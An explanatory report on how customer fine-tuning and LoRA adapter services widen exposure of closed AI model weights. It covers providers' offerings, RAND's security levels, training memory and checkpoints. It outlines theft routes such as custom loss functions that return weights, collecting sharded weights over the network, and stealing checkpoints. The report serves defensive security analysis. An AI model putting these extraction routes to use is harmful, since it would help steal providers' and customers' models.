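# How Customer Fine-Tuning and Adapter Serving Expose AI Model Weights

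## What fine-tuning services do, and who still offers them

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. Most of them are stored in big rectangular tables, or matrices. The program turns text into numbers, multiplies those numbers by one matrix after another, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Running a model this way is called inference, and it reads the weights without changing them. Training is the process that sets the weights. The computer predicts some text, measures how wrong the prediction was, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

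Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish these files, which makes their models open-weight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main models private and sell access over the internet, so those models are called closed.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller dataset, for example to teach it a company's house style or a narrow technical task. A company can't fine-tune a closed model on its own systems because it doesn't have the weights. The developer, or a cloud company with the developer's permission, has to run the training. The customer's data, jobs and sometimes code therefore end up in systems that also hold the base weights, which are the shared model's parameters before any customer's fine-tuning.

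### Three ways to tune and two ways to store the result

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples that each pair a prompt with a correct answer. Training makes the correct answer more probable, token by token. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends starting with 50 good examples and sets a minimum of 10.

In preference fine-tuning, the customer supplies two answers to each prompt and marks the better one. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using the model before tuning as the reference.

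In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a function that scores the model's answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing one. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* uses the example of placing arithmetic signs between the digits 1 to 9 to make a total of 100. The method is costly, and Microsoft pauses any such job when the bill reaches $5,000.

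Whatever the method, there is a separate choice about which numbers training may change. Full fine-tuning may change every parameter, so it produces a second model as large as the first. The cheaper and more common choice is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts for one customer while the base weights stay fixed. The usual kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA adds two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and the tuned model behaves as if it had the matrix

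W' = W + BA

The rank, r, is small. Implementations often also multiply BA by a constant, which makes no difference here. When an input x reaches this point in the model, the computer calculates Wx as before and adds B(Ax).

An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix holds 67,108,864 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each hold 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers, for a total of 262,144, or 0.39% of the matrix. At two bytes per number, the matrix takes up about 134 megabytes and the pair about half a megabyte. An adapter contains such a pair for many of the model's matrices, and each pair is small relative to its matrix.

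LoRA, which Microsoft uses for these jobs, leaves the original weight matrix W whole and learns a low-rank change to it, BA. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes the method as "approximating the original high-rank matrix with a lower-rank one", which is wrong if taken literally. The distinction matters for security because an adapter is not a compressed copy of the base model and is of little use without W. Somebody who has both can add BA to W and save the sum as a merged checkpoint, which is a complete model.

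### One request and one job

An ordinary inference request changes no weights and creates no new file of weights. A customer's application sends a prompt and an account key to a front-end server, which checks the key and the account's limits. The server passes the prompt to a machine whose chips already hold the weights in memory. The chips compute the answer one token at a time, and the text goes back to the customer. The provider may keep a record afterwards. OpenAI's Responses API, a developer interface, stores responses for 30 days by default.

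A fine-tuning job involves an uploaded dataset, a training cluster, metrics, checkpoints, a registry of finished models and a deployment step. The worked example in OpenAI's guide shows most of these. The customer uploads a file of examples, which is 1,058 bytes and has no expiry date, and receives an identifier for it. The customer then creates a job by naming that file, a training method and a base model, here GPT-4.1 nano. Customers can also start from a model they tuned earlier.

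Next, a training cluster loads the weights and reads the customer's file. Where this happens depends on the price. Microsoft's standard tier keeps training in the customer's chosen region. A cheaper "global" tier uses spare capacity elsewhere and copies "data and weights" to wherever the training runs. Microsoft doesn't specify whether it means the base model's weights or the customer's. A third tier runs on idle machines, and Microsoft may interrupt the job and resume it later.

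While the job runs, the customer can watch metrics such as the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the examples, and the share of tokens it predicts correctly. OpenAI's example job made ten passes through the file and finished in about 15 minutes. After each pass, or epoch, the system saves a checkpoint, which is a snapshot of the tuned model. Both companies keep the last three, in case the model did well early on and then began to memorise the examples. OpenAI calls each of these a "full model checkpoint", which means that customers can use it like any other model. The stored file could still contain either a whole model or only an adapter. Microsoft's customers can also pause a job, which produces an extra checkpoint once it has passed safety evaluations, and they can copy checkpoints between subscriptions.

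The finished model gets a name in the provider's registry, such as ft:gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14:openai::BTz2REMH, and at OpenAI the customer can immediately use that name in an ordinary request. Microsoft makes deployment a separate step, which requires a more privileged role than training does and costs an hourly fee whether or not anyone uses the model. If a deployment sits idle for more than 15 days, Microsoft deletes it, but the tuned model stays in storage and the customer can redeploy it at any time.

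### Forms of service

The walk-through describes a managed job, the form of fine-tuning that gives the customer the least freedom. The customer provides the data and may set the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate. All the training code is the provider's, except that in reinforcement fine-tuning the customer may write the code for the grader.

A programmable training interface gives the customer more control over the process. The customer writes the training loop, the part of the program that decides what to train on next and when to update the weights, and the provider runs the heavy computation on its own chips. In November 2026, Microsoft released a public preview of a service of this kind, Programmed Training, on Foundry, its platform for building with AI models. Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, describes it as "Write the loop and Foundry runs the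 GPUs". In June of that year, Microsoft had named Tinker, the training interface of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, as Foundry's way of changing a model's weights after its original training.

With a custom container, the customer packages a whole training program, including its libraries, and rents machines to run it. General machine-learning platforms such as Azure Machine Learning and Amazon SageMaker work this way. This approach suits open-weight models, whose weights anyone may read, but is less suited to closed models because a program that can load the weights can in principle copy them.

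The customer can also train the adapter elsewhere and upload only the finished adapter. Microsoft's *AI on Azure* notes that training and serving a model are separate jobs, and that a platform may handle only one. In October 2026 Microsoft began a preview that handles serving. Microsoft's *From fine-tuning to shared serving* explains that customers can deploy several compatible LoRA adapters without setting up separate computing capacity for each. This option, too, is mostly for open-weight models. Training an adapter requires running the base model forwards and backwards many times, so anyone who trained it outside the provider's systems must already have had the base weights, or access to another service that did.

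### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI did more than any other company to make managed fine-tuning familiar. It opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and later said that thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. It is now closing the service in stages, according to its list of deprecations. On 7 May 2026 it notified developers and stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also stopped accepting them from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to create a job.

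Models that customers have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano and the tuned versions of both. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" variants will shut down on 14 January 2027, along with all their tuned versions. A customer who runs a last fine-tuning job on 5 January will therefore get about nine days of service from the resulting model, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity after the shutdown, which it does in some cases.

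OpenAI says it is closing self-serve fine-tuning because customers need fine-tuning less than they did. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it was seeing fewer uses that require tuning. Neither the quoted passages nor the public notice mentions the security of weights, and there is no good reason to infer that motive.

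Falling demand is a plausible explanation, but probably not for every kind of customer. Sawers reports that, according to Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools, a small group of firms, such as the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, does more training than ever, using its own specialists and clusters. Voss says everyone else now works on improving the prompts and tools around a model they don't train. If Voss is right, the simple managed job is losing customers while the programmable interface gains customers who want much more control over what happens during training.

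### Who offers what at the end of 2026

Customers can still train OpenAI's models after OpenAI's exit, because Microsoft also sells the service. In February 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, promised existing customers more time to train those two models and advertised this as available only from Microsoft. The retirement schedule that Microsoft had published by June extends the same treatment to the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini. Under the two companies' schedules, tuned models remain available much longer on Microsoft's systems than on OpenAI's.

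| Base model | OpenAI: tuned versions stop | Microsoft: training ends for new customers | Microsoft: training ends for existing customers | Microsoft: tuned versions stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 or later | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026 | 14 April 2027 or later | 14 October 2027 |
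| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 14 April 2027 or later | 14 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 16 October 2026 | 16 April 2027 or later | 16 October 2027 |

On that schedule, a company that first comes to Microsoft in December 2026 will be too late to fine-tune any of the six. The only newer OpenAI model that Microsoft's managed jobs support is GPT-5, from August 2025. Microsoft offers only reinforcement fine-tuning for it, and only to invited customers. None of these models is close to OpenAI's current best, so a thief who stole weights through one of these jobs would get a model at least a year old. Microsoft's managed jobs also support a few models that it classes as open-source, including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, all in preview as of May.

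The evidence for Google and Anthropic is thinner. Sawers reported in May 2026 that business customers could still get managed fine-tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for machine learning, and of Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models. He covered this in one sentence and didn't say which versions. The Claude arrangement is like the one between OpenAI and Microsoft, where one company's closed model is trained on another's cloud. Microsoft also lists one small model from the French developer Mistral, Ministral-3B, for supervised fine-tuning in preview. The list doesn't show what Mistral sells under its own name.

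Amazon has the widest documented fine-tuning offer for a closed model, its own Nova family. According to AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI*, customers can apply supervised or reinforcement fine-tuning to Nova models, including Nova 2.0, and can also continue pre-training on more text. They can choose from three platforms. Bedrock hides the infrastructure, SageMaker training jobs expose more of the settings, and SageMaker HyperPod lets customers create and manage the cluster themselves, though it must use what AWS calls restricted instance groups. AWS offers both LoRA and full-rank training, its term for full fine-tuning. Full-rank training produces an altered version of the entire closed model, and AWS describes the storage bucket that receives a training job's output as Amazon-owned.

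## What it means for a service to widen weight exposure

The exposure of a model's weights is the set of copies, interfaces, code paths and identities through which somebody could read the weights or work out something about them. Launching a fine-tuning service usually adds at least one copy of the base weights, but extra copies are only part of the added danger.

A copy is anything that holds the weights, such as a file in storage, a backup, or the memory of a running chip. An interface is a point where a person or program can send input and get back a result that depends on the weights. A code path is a program that can access the weights while it runs, along with every library it calls. An identity is an account with permission to read the weights. Some belong to staff, but many are service identities, the machine accounts that jobs run under.

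A service widens exposure if it adds something to any of these four sets.

| Part of exposure | What ordinary inference already involves | What fine-tuning may add |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Stored files, and weights loaded on serving chips | Weights on a training cluster, and checkpoints that may be whole models |
| Interfaces | Prompts in, text out | Dataset uploads, job settings, training metrics, checkpoint transfers |
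| Code paths | Serving software | Training software, file readers, sometimes the customer's own code |
| Identities | Serving accounts and the staff who run them | The account a training job runs under, and those that store and deploy its results |

This is a low standard. A new service meets it whether it adds five entries that no attacker could ever use or one that an unskilled attacker could. Judging whether the chance of a loss goes up, and by how much, requires evidence about attackers and defences.

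### Three kinds of loss

The worst outcome for a provider is theft of the base weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), explains that a thief would then need only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The report estimates that running the model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief could use it without restrictions or monitoring.

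A provider can also leak information about a model's weights even if nobody copies the weight files. RAND cites an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used ordinary customer access to extract the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models. These matrices link tokens to the lists of numbers that the models work with. A rival couldn't run a model with only its embedding matrix, but could learn something about the model's design from it.

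The third kind of loss falls on the customer. An intruder might take a customer's adapter or training data without touching the base weights. RAND's study doesn't cover this, because it deals only with the theft, copying or mimicry of advanced models' weights. Yet this may be the more likely result of a break-in at a fine-tuning platform. When security researchers broke through the defences of Google's Vertex AI, the models they could reach were customers' tuned models.

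Mixing up these losses leads to mistakes about defences. RAND suggests letting researchers run their own code beside the weights but capping the output, for example at 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to leak and a 100-megabyte adapter about ten days, but a fact such as the width of a layer would leak at once.

RAND also counts distillation, training a new model to imitate an existing one's answers, as a way of stealing a model. Distillation needs only the answers any paying customer can get, so a fine-tuning service probably adds little to this risk.

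### RAND's advice, applied to fine-tuning

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to get at weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting a flaw in machine-learning software. It then estimated how likely each was to work for five classes of attacker, ranging from roughly one amateur with several days and $1,000 to a state operation with about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these classes. A system at SL3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and one at SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

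RAND discusses customer fine-tuning only briefly, as part of public API deployment, one of five settings in which a developer has to protect its weights. None of its 38 attack vectors is specific to fine-tuning. The closest is the existence of additional, less secure copies, such as training checkpoints left behind by accident. Against a company with only basic security, the experts gave an amateur a 20–40% chance of getting closer to the weights this way, and the two classes of state attacker a chance above 80%.

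From SL2 upwards, RAND recommends that a developer keep every copy of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each deliberate copy of the full weights. Full fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with this rule because a job may automatically save a whole altered model after every pass through the data, and executives can't realistically approve each one. RAND doesn't address whether a customer's altered version counts as "the weights", though the difference would matter little to a thief.

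The other main recommendation is to harden interfaces so that even authorised people can't read the weights directly. For fine-tuning at SL3, RAND suggests offering trusted researchers two operations. One takes an input, already converted into numbers, and returns the final layer's output. The other takes gradients for that output, which are numbers showing how it should change to reduce the error, and works backwards to return gradients for the input. As described, these operations aren't enough for LoRA, because its matrices sit inside the model and need their own gradients. The provider would have to calculate those internally or widen the interface.

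RAND's most specific warning is about the loss function, which is the formula that training tries to minimise. An engineer who can run the model with any loss function and see the resulting loss can, it says, easily extract the weights. Some ordinary loss functions include a penalty on large weights, so the formula can refer to the weights directly. Someone free to write any formula could write one that returns the first weight, then another that returns the second, and so on. At SL5, RAND would therefore put the model in special hardware that supports only inference and fine-tuning and restricts the choice of loss function. It knew of no such device, and it left open how to stop weights leaking through gradients.

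The output limits also restrict adapter downloads. At SL4, RAND suggests that the total data leaving a protected system in a year might be capped at about 5% of the size of the weights, though it says the threshold needs more research. The rank-16 LoRA pair described earlier is 0.39% of the size of its matrix. If a whole adapter were the same fraction of its model's size, the thirteenth to leave the system in a year would exceed the cap. Providers could avoid this by using smaller adapters or keeping them within the system, but a service that let thousands of customers download adapters of that size could not stay under the cap.

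### What later standards require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, is part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most capable models comply with the EU's AI Act. It turns much of RAND's advice into commitments. Developers who sign must keep a registry of every device and location that stores a model's unreleased parameters. They must review any software interface that can reach the parameters and reduce the risk of theft with methods such as output limits. At least every six months, they must check which people and programs have access. They must also check training data for signs of tampering, to prevent sabotage rather than theft.

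The chapter's security commitments have no separate rules for customer fine-tuning or for weights on another company's cloud, but their wording is broad enough to cover both. A registry of "all devices and locations" would have to include a partner's training cluster, and a training interface counts as a software interface with access to the parameters. It's less clear whether a customer's fully fine-tuned version needs its own entry in the registry.

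The European Commission also grants a large exemption from the code's security commitment for any model less capable than one that anyone can download. The exemption probably already covers GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two of the model families that customers have most often been able to fine-tune. If so, the commitment doesn't require a fine-tuning service to protect their weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sorts precautions by what a model can do and who might want to steal it. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), also from Anthropic, lists protecting the weights from theft as one of their two aims. The 2026 policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts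 needed to develop new biological weapons, or automate the work of top research teams, but Anthropic doesn't promise to do so unilaterally.

These documents are hardest to reconcile with current services in third-party environments. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required the company to document how its models would meet the security criteria even on a partner's systems. RAND is stricter. Its SL3 benchmark gives no third-party service access to the weights, and RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide the isolation that SL4 requires. A developer that followed RAND strictly couldn't have its most dangerous models tuned on another company's standard cloud.

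### Does a wider exposure mean a greater risk?

The argument that fine-tuning endangers base weights has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Fine-tuning adds copies of the weights and paths to them.
2. Tenants, the customers who share the provider's systems, can influence some of those copies and paths.
3. The isolation between tenants and the weights sometimes fails.
4. So a fine-tuning service raises the chance of losing the weights.

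Premise 1 looks trivial given how many copies of the weights already exist. A provider that serves a popular model has to keep its weights loaded on many chips around the clock, while OpenAI's example training job took about 15 minutes. If every copy were equally easy to steal, the training copies would add very little to the risk of theft.

But copies aren't equally easy to steal. Servers in an inference fleet tend to resemble one another, so a defence that works on one should work on the rest, and a thousand more servers may add little exposure. A training cluster runs different software, takes in files from outside and writes large files of its own, so one copy there can matter more than a thousand additional serving copies. RAND similarly warns that an otherwise well-defended developer can still lose its weights through a less secure copy. The objection refutes an argument based on counting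 copies, but it doesn't refute premise 1.

Premise 2 is weaker than it seems for managed jobs. The customer supplies text and a few settings, and anyone with an account can already send text to the model. A supervised fine-tuning job may give the customer little more influence over the provider's machines than a long prompt does.

Text can still do damage if the software reading it has a flaw. RAND lists several in common machine-learning tools, including one disclosed in December 2023 in Transformers, a widely used library from the company Hugging Face. Missing input checks let an attacker run code remotely. The objection weakens further as customers gain more freedom. A customer who writes a grader or a training loop influences much more than one who uploads a spreadsheet of questions and answers, and one who can choose the loss function may be able to do damage without a software flaw.

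Premise 3 is hard to dispute as a claim about shared computing. In January 2024, researchers revealed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics chips that let one program read what another had left in the chip's memory, possibly including model weights. An earlier attack called ChaosDB made it possible to take over customers' accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. But neither case involved stealing a closed model's base weights through a fine-tuning job, and neither do any of RAND's hundreds of real examples. Providers can also avoid some of the failures that come from sharing by running training on dedicated machines.

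The lack of a public case is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. This secrecy isn't evidence that thefts through fine-tuning have happened, though. Isolation does fail, but nobody can tell from the public record how often it fails in this setting.

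That leaves the conclusion. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a provider has a 5% chance each year of losing its weights by other routes, and that fine-tuning adds an independent 1% chance. The total is then

1 − (0.95 × 0.99) = 5.95%

If every attacker who could get in through the training cluster could also get in through the inference fleet, the total would stay at 5%. This possible overlap is a better objection than the number of live copies. RAND's answer is that different kinds of attack often give an attacker independent ways to reach the weights. At SL3, RAND makes shrinking the attack surface the main theme and quotes security researcher Mark Dowd's remark that "the attack surface is the vulnerability". That is sound advice for a defender who can't know which flaw an attacker will find, but it doesn't show that the training cluster adds the missing 1%.

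Even if theft becomes more likely, the loss may be smaller, because the models on offer are often old or small, as OpenAI's are on Microsoft's platform. This applies less well to Amazon's Nova 2.0 models. Old weights can also help a competitor. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, and a developer may still be using those techniques in its latest models.

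Broad permissions can cancel the benefit of letting customers tune only older models. If the service identity that runs jobs on an old model can read the whole weight store, someone who breaks into one of those jobs can also reach the newest model. The break-in would expose only the old model if the identity could read only that model's files. An assessment that looks only at which models customers may tune could therefore miss the most valuable weights a job can reach.

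### Two hard cases

A provider can train LoRA adapters using weights it has already loaded for inference. Full fine-tuning needs its own copy of the weights, because it would otherwise change the model that other customers are using. With LoRA, the number of copies stays the same, so anyone who measured exposure by counting copies would conclude that it had not changed.

Training on the serving machine still widens exposure, because the machine now has to run training code, accept training data and report metrics, and the training job needs an identity that can reach the loaded weights. If the training software runs inside the same program as the model, a flaw in it could expose everything, but the added exposure is small if the software can only request a short list of reviewed operations. Sharing the machine also puts training jobs next to other people's prompts. A separate cluster would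 need another copy of the base weights but might keep customers' data further apart.

An adapter can stay with the provider throughout. The customer trains it through a managed job and uses the tuned model by name, but cannot download anything. Storing the adapter adds no copy of the base weights, and if an intruder steals it, the customer bears the loss.

This service widens the exposure of the base weights too, though perhaps only slightly. The provider needs software to train and load the adapter, and accounts to run that software. The customer can also probe the model in a new way, by choosing the training data and comparing the model's answers before and after training. If the provider keeps the adapter in-house, the customer can't study the file directly, but can still probe the model this way, and the provider still needs the extra software and accounts.

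A service widens weight exposure if the provider saves a merged checkpoint, which combines the adapter with the original model's weights. The customer sees the same model name and still can't download the model, but a thief who took that file would have something worth nearly as much as the original.

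## What a training job holds in memory: weights, gradients and optimizer state

A fine-tuning job holds the whole model in memory while it runs, so a thief doesn't need to wait for it to save a merged checkpoint. This memory is on the accelerators, the graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips that do the arithmetic. In full fine-tuning, the weights used in the calculation make up an eighth of the data that the job keeps for each parameter, and much of the rest would be of little use to a thief.

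### One training step

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of the customer's examples through the model, layer by layer. Memory holds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next. Inference can discard most activations as it goes, but training keeps them for later in the step. At the end of the pass, the program calculates the loss, a single number.

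The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first, calculating a gradient for each trainable weight. The gradient measures how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The program can free each layer's activations once it has used them, so gradients gradually replace activations in memory.

Finally, the optimizer turns the gradients into changes to the weights. The most common optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight w. If g is the current gradient, and leaving out a small correction for the first few steps, the update is

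m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm / (√v + ε)

The first average, m, smooths the gradient over recent steps, and the second, v, tracks its typical size. The learning rate η sets the size of each change, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. β₁ and β₂, commonly 0.9 and 0.999, control how slowly the averages discount older gradients. After the update, the job can discard the gradients but must keep w, m and v for the next step.

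### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Chips multiply low-precision numbers fastest, so most large training runs use mixed precision, with 16-bit numbers for the multiplications and 32-bit numbers for the updates. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, worked out how much memory this takes with Adam. Each parameter needs 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit copy of the weight, 4 for m and 4 for v:

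2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes

The 32-bit copies, known as master weights, preserve many small updates that would otherwise be lost to rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If the optimizer changes a weight of 0.02 by 0.00001, the result rounds back to its original value. The 32-bit copy can record that change, and after several more like it, the 16-bit copy changes too. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) describes this problem in robot-control models.

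*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the conventional figure of 16 bytes per parameter, but real jobs vary. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes a layout that stores the parameters only in 32 bits and converts them to 16 bits when the chips use them. Some optimizers store m and v in 8 bits each, which would cut the total to 10 bytes per parameter.

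None of these figures includes activations, whose size depends on how much text the job processes at once. Rajbhandari and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Its 16-bit weights take up 3 GB and its full training state 24 GB, but a batch of 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens adds roughly 60 GB of activations. Saving only some activations and recalculating the others reduces this to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation.

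For a model with 70 billion parameters, the weights alone take 140 GB at 16 bits, 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. Full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 GB.

LoRA needs much less memory because the frozen base weights have no gradients, master copies or running averages. The chips must still read those weights in both the forward and backward passes, since the error signal travels back through them to reach adapters in earlier layers. An adapter with 0.39% as many parameters as the model, like the rank-16 example above, has about 273 million. At 16 bytes per parameter, it adds about 4.4 GB.

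The base can also be quantised, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. *QLoRA* (2023) popularised training an adapter over a frozen 4-bit base. The chips convert the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits as they use them, and the adapter stays at higher precision throughout.

| 70-billion-parameter model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, 16-bit base | LoRA, 4-bit base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used in the calculation | 140 GB | 140.5 GB | 35.5 GB |
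| Gradients | 140 GB | 0.5 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Master weights | 280 GB | 1.1 GB | 1.1 GB |
| First average, m | 280 GB | 1.1 GB | 1.1 GB |
| Second average, v | 280 GB | 1.1 GB | 1.1 GB |
| Total before activations | 1,120 GB | about 144 GB | about 39 GB |

Measurements roughly support the last column. *FinLoRA* (2024) reports that, with a 4-bit base model, adapter training used 42.8 GB and inference used 37.8 GB. The model probably has 70 billion parameters, judging by its memory use. Training an adapter this way takes only slightly more memory than serving the model.

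### Which parts a thief would want

Of the 1,120 GB in full fine-tuning, 420 GB is two copies of the same model, the 16-bit weights and the master weights. The 16-bit copy is usually enough for a thief. If the provider stores its base weights in 16 bits, the master weights start out as the same numbers padded with zeros, and any extra digits that appear later come from the customer's training. The master weights would be more valuable if the provider had loaded them from a 32-bit original. After the first update, neither copy is exactly the base model, but fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that the difference would hardly matter to a thief.

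The other 700 GB mostly reflects the customer's data. For a layer that calculates y = Wx, the gradient for W is

G = Σ δₜxₜᵀ

The gradient G is a sum over the tokens in the batch. For each token t, xₜ is the layer's input, and δₜ measures how the loss would change if the layer's output changed. Both come from running the customer's text through the model, so G depends on the weights indirectly but contains no copy of them. The running averages m and v combine gradients from many batches. With the usual settings, a batch's contribution to m halves about every seven steps, and its contribution to v halves about every 700.

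An intruder who copied these numbers might learn something about the customer's training data but couldn't run a model with them. The numbers also wouldn't help much with further training, because anyone who has the weights can restart Adam with both averages at zero.

Activations are also mostly the customer's data in processed form, but in principle they can reveal weights. Someone who had both the inputs and the outputs of an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix for at least 8,192 sufficiently varied tokens could solve for the matrix, apart from rounding errors. An intruder who could read the accelerator's memory wouldn't need to do this, since the matrix is there too, so the method would matter only if a system sent activations somewhere less secure. Jobs that save memory by recalculating activations often keep only the input to each block of layers, which makes solving for the weights much harder.

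### How much a quantised copy is worth

Full fine-tuning normally needs the weights in at least 16 bits, while a serving machine may have only a quantised copy. If the 16-bit copy is much more valuable, a training cluster is a better target than a serving fleet.

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a few values. Nvidia's NVFP4 format stores each weight as a 4-bit code for a value between −6 and 6, and every group of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scale that multiplies those values to fit the original weights. The scales bring the average to about 4.5 bits per weight, so a 70-billion-parameter model would take up about 39 GB.

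Quantising large models to 4 bits now barely lowers their scores on standard tests. In *Replay the Curvature*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) converted a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to NVFP4. Across seven benchmarks, the quantised models achieved 99.35% and 100.84% of the 16-bit versions' scores, respectively. The Llama model's apparent improvement is presumably noise.

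Quantization degrades smaller models more. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models of five sizes after subtracting the score expected from guessing. At 8 bits, no model's score fell. At 4 bits, the 14-billion-parameter model kept 98.1% of its score, but the 0.6-billion-parameter model kept only 70.8%. At 2 bits, the best of the five kept only 8.4%.

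Benchmark scores can also hide quantisation damage in agents, which use software tools over many steps. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on simulated customer-service tasks. Quantising Gemma-4-31B to 4 bits lowered its score on telecoms tasks only from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of its tool calls that named an unavailable tool rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The test allows ten failed calls per conversation, so the model usually had time to recover. If the test had allowed only two, the quantised model would have scored 16.7 points below the original. Most of the other models showed no significant damage, and 8-bit versions were almost as good as the originals. However, *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which 4-bit models lost 1–3% on tool use but 10–15% on realistic applications.

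For a thief who only wants to use a large model, a 4-bit copy would therefore be nearly as good as a 16-bit one and easier to steal. At RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, a 140 GB 16-bit copy would take about 40 years to leak, and a 35 GB 4-bit copy about ten.

The 16-bit copy is more useful to someone who wants to keep training the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, shows how much the training and serving copies can differ. For the model's expert layers, which hold sets of weights that run only for some tokens, the optimizer keeps 32-bit master weights. Training repeatedly rounds these to 4 bits so that the model learns to work at that precision, and inference uses only the 4-bit version. Someone who stole the 4-bit version could run the model as well as the developer does, but wouldn't have the more precise weights that the developer trains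 from.

Serving only quantised weights would make further training somewhat harder for a thief but wouldn't prevent it, since someone has already fine-tuned a leaked quantised model. In January 2024 somebody posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was his company's. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him as blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer for leaking a quantised version of an old model. A Hugging Face user converted the 5-bit weights to 16 bits, which can't restore the lost precision but puts the weights in a format that ordinary training software accepts. Someone else then fine-tuned the converted model and published the result as *Senku 70B Full GGUF*.

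### How training state leaves the accelerator

The 1,120 GB needed for full fine-tuning won't fit on one chip, so the job has to divide it. Rajbhandari and colleagues' method can shard all of it, giving each chip a different part. With 64 chips, each would hold 17.5 GB. But a chip needs a layer's complete weights to do its share of the work, so the chips send one another the missing parts just before using them and discard them afterwards. This happens once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass.

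Sharding therefore gives the weights only limited protection. A single machine holds only part of the model at any moment, but an intruder who controlled it could collect the rest within one step by saving what arrived over the network. When inference uses several chips, each chip often keeps a fixed part of every matrix and exchanges activations instead of weights. Even so, the complete 16-bit model in this example would fit on one machine with eight 80 GB chips.

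Long jobs also write restart checkpoints to storage so that they can continue after a fault or interruption. A checkpoint needs the master weights and both running averages, but not the 16-bit weights or the gradients, which the job can recreate. For full fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model, the checkpoint takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB, and includes a complete model. The LoRA job's checkpoint is about 3.3 GB and leaves out the base weights, because the job can reload them from their original location. *BitSnap* (2025) shrinks checkpoints by storing the 32-bit running averages, the part least useful to a thief, in 8 bits.

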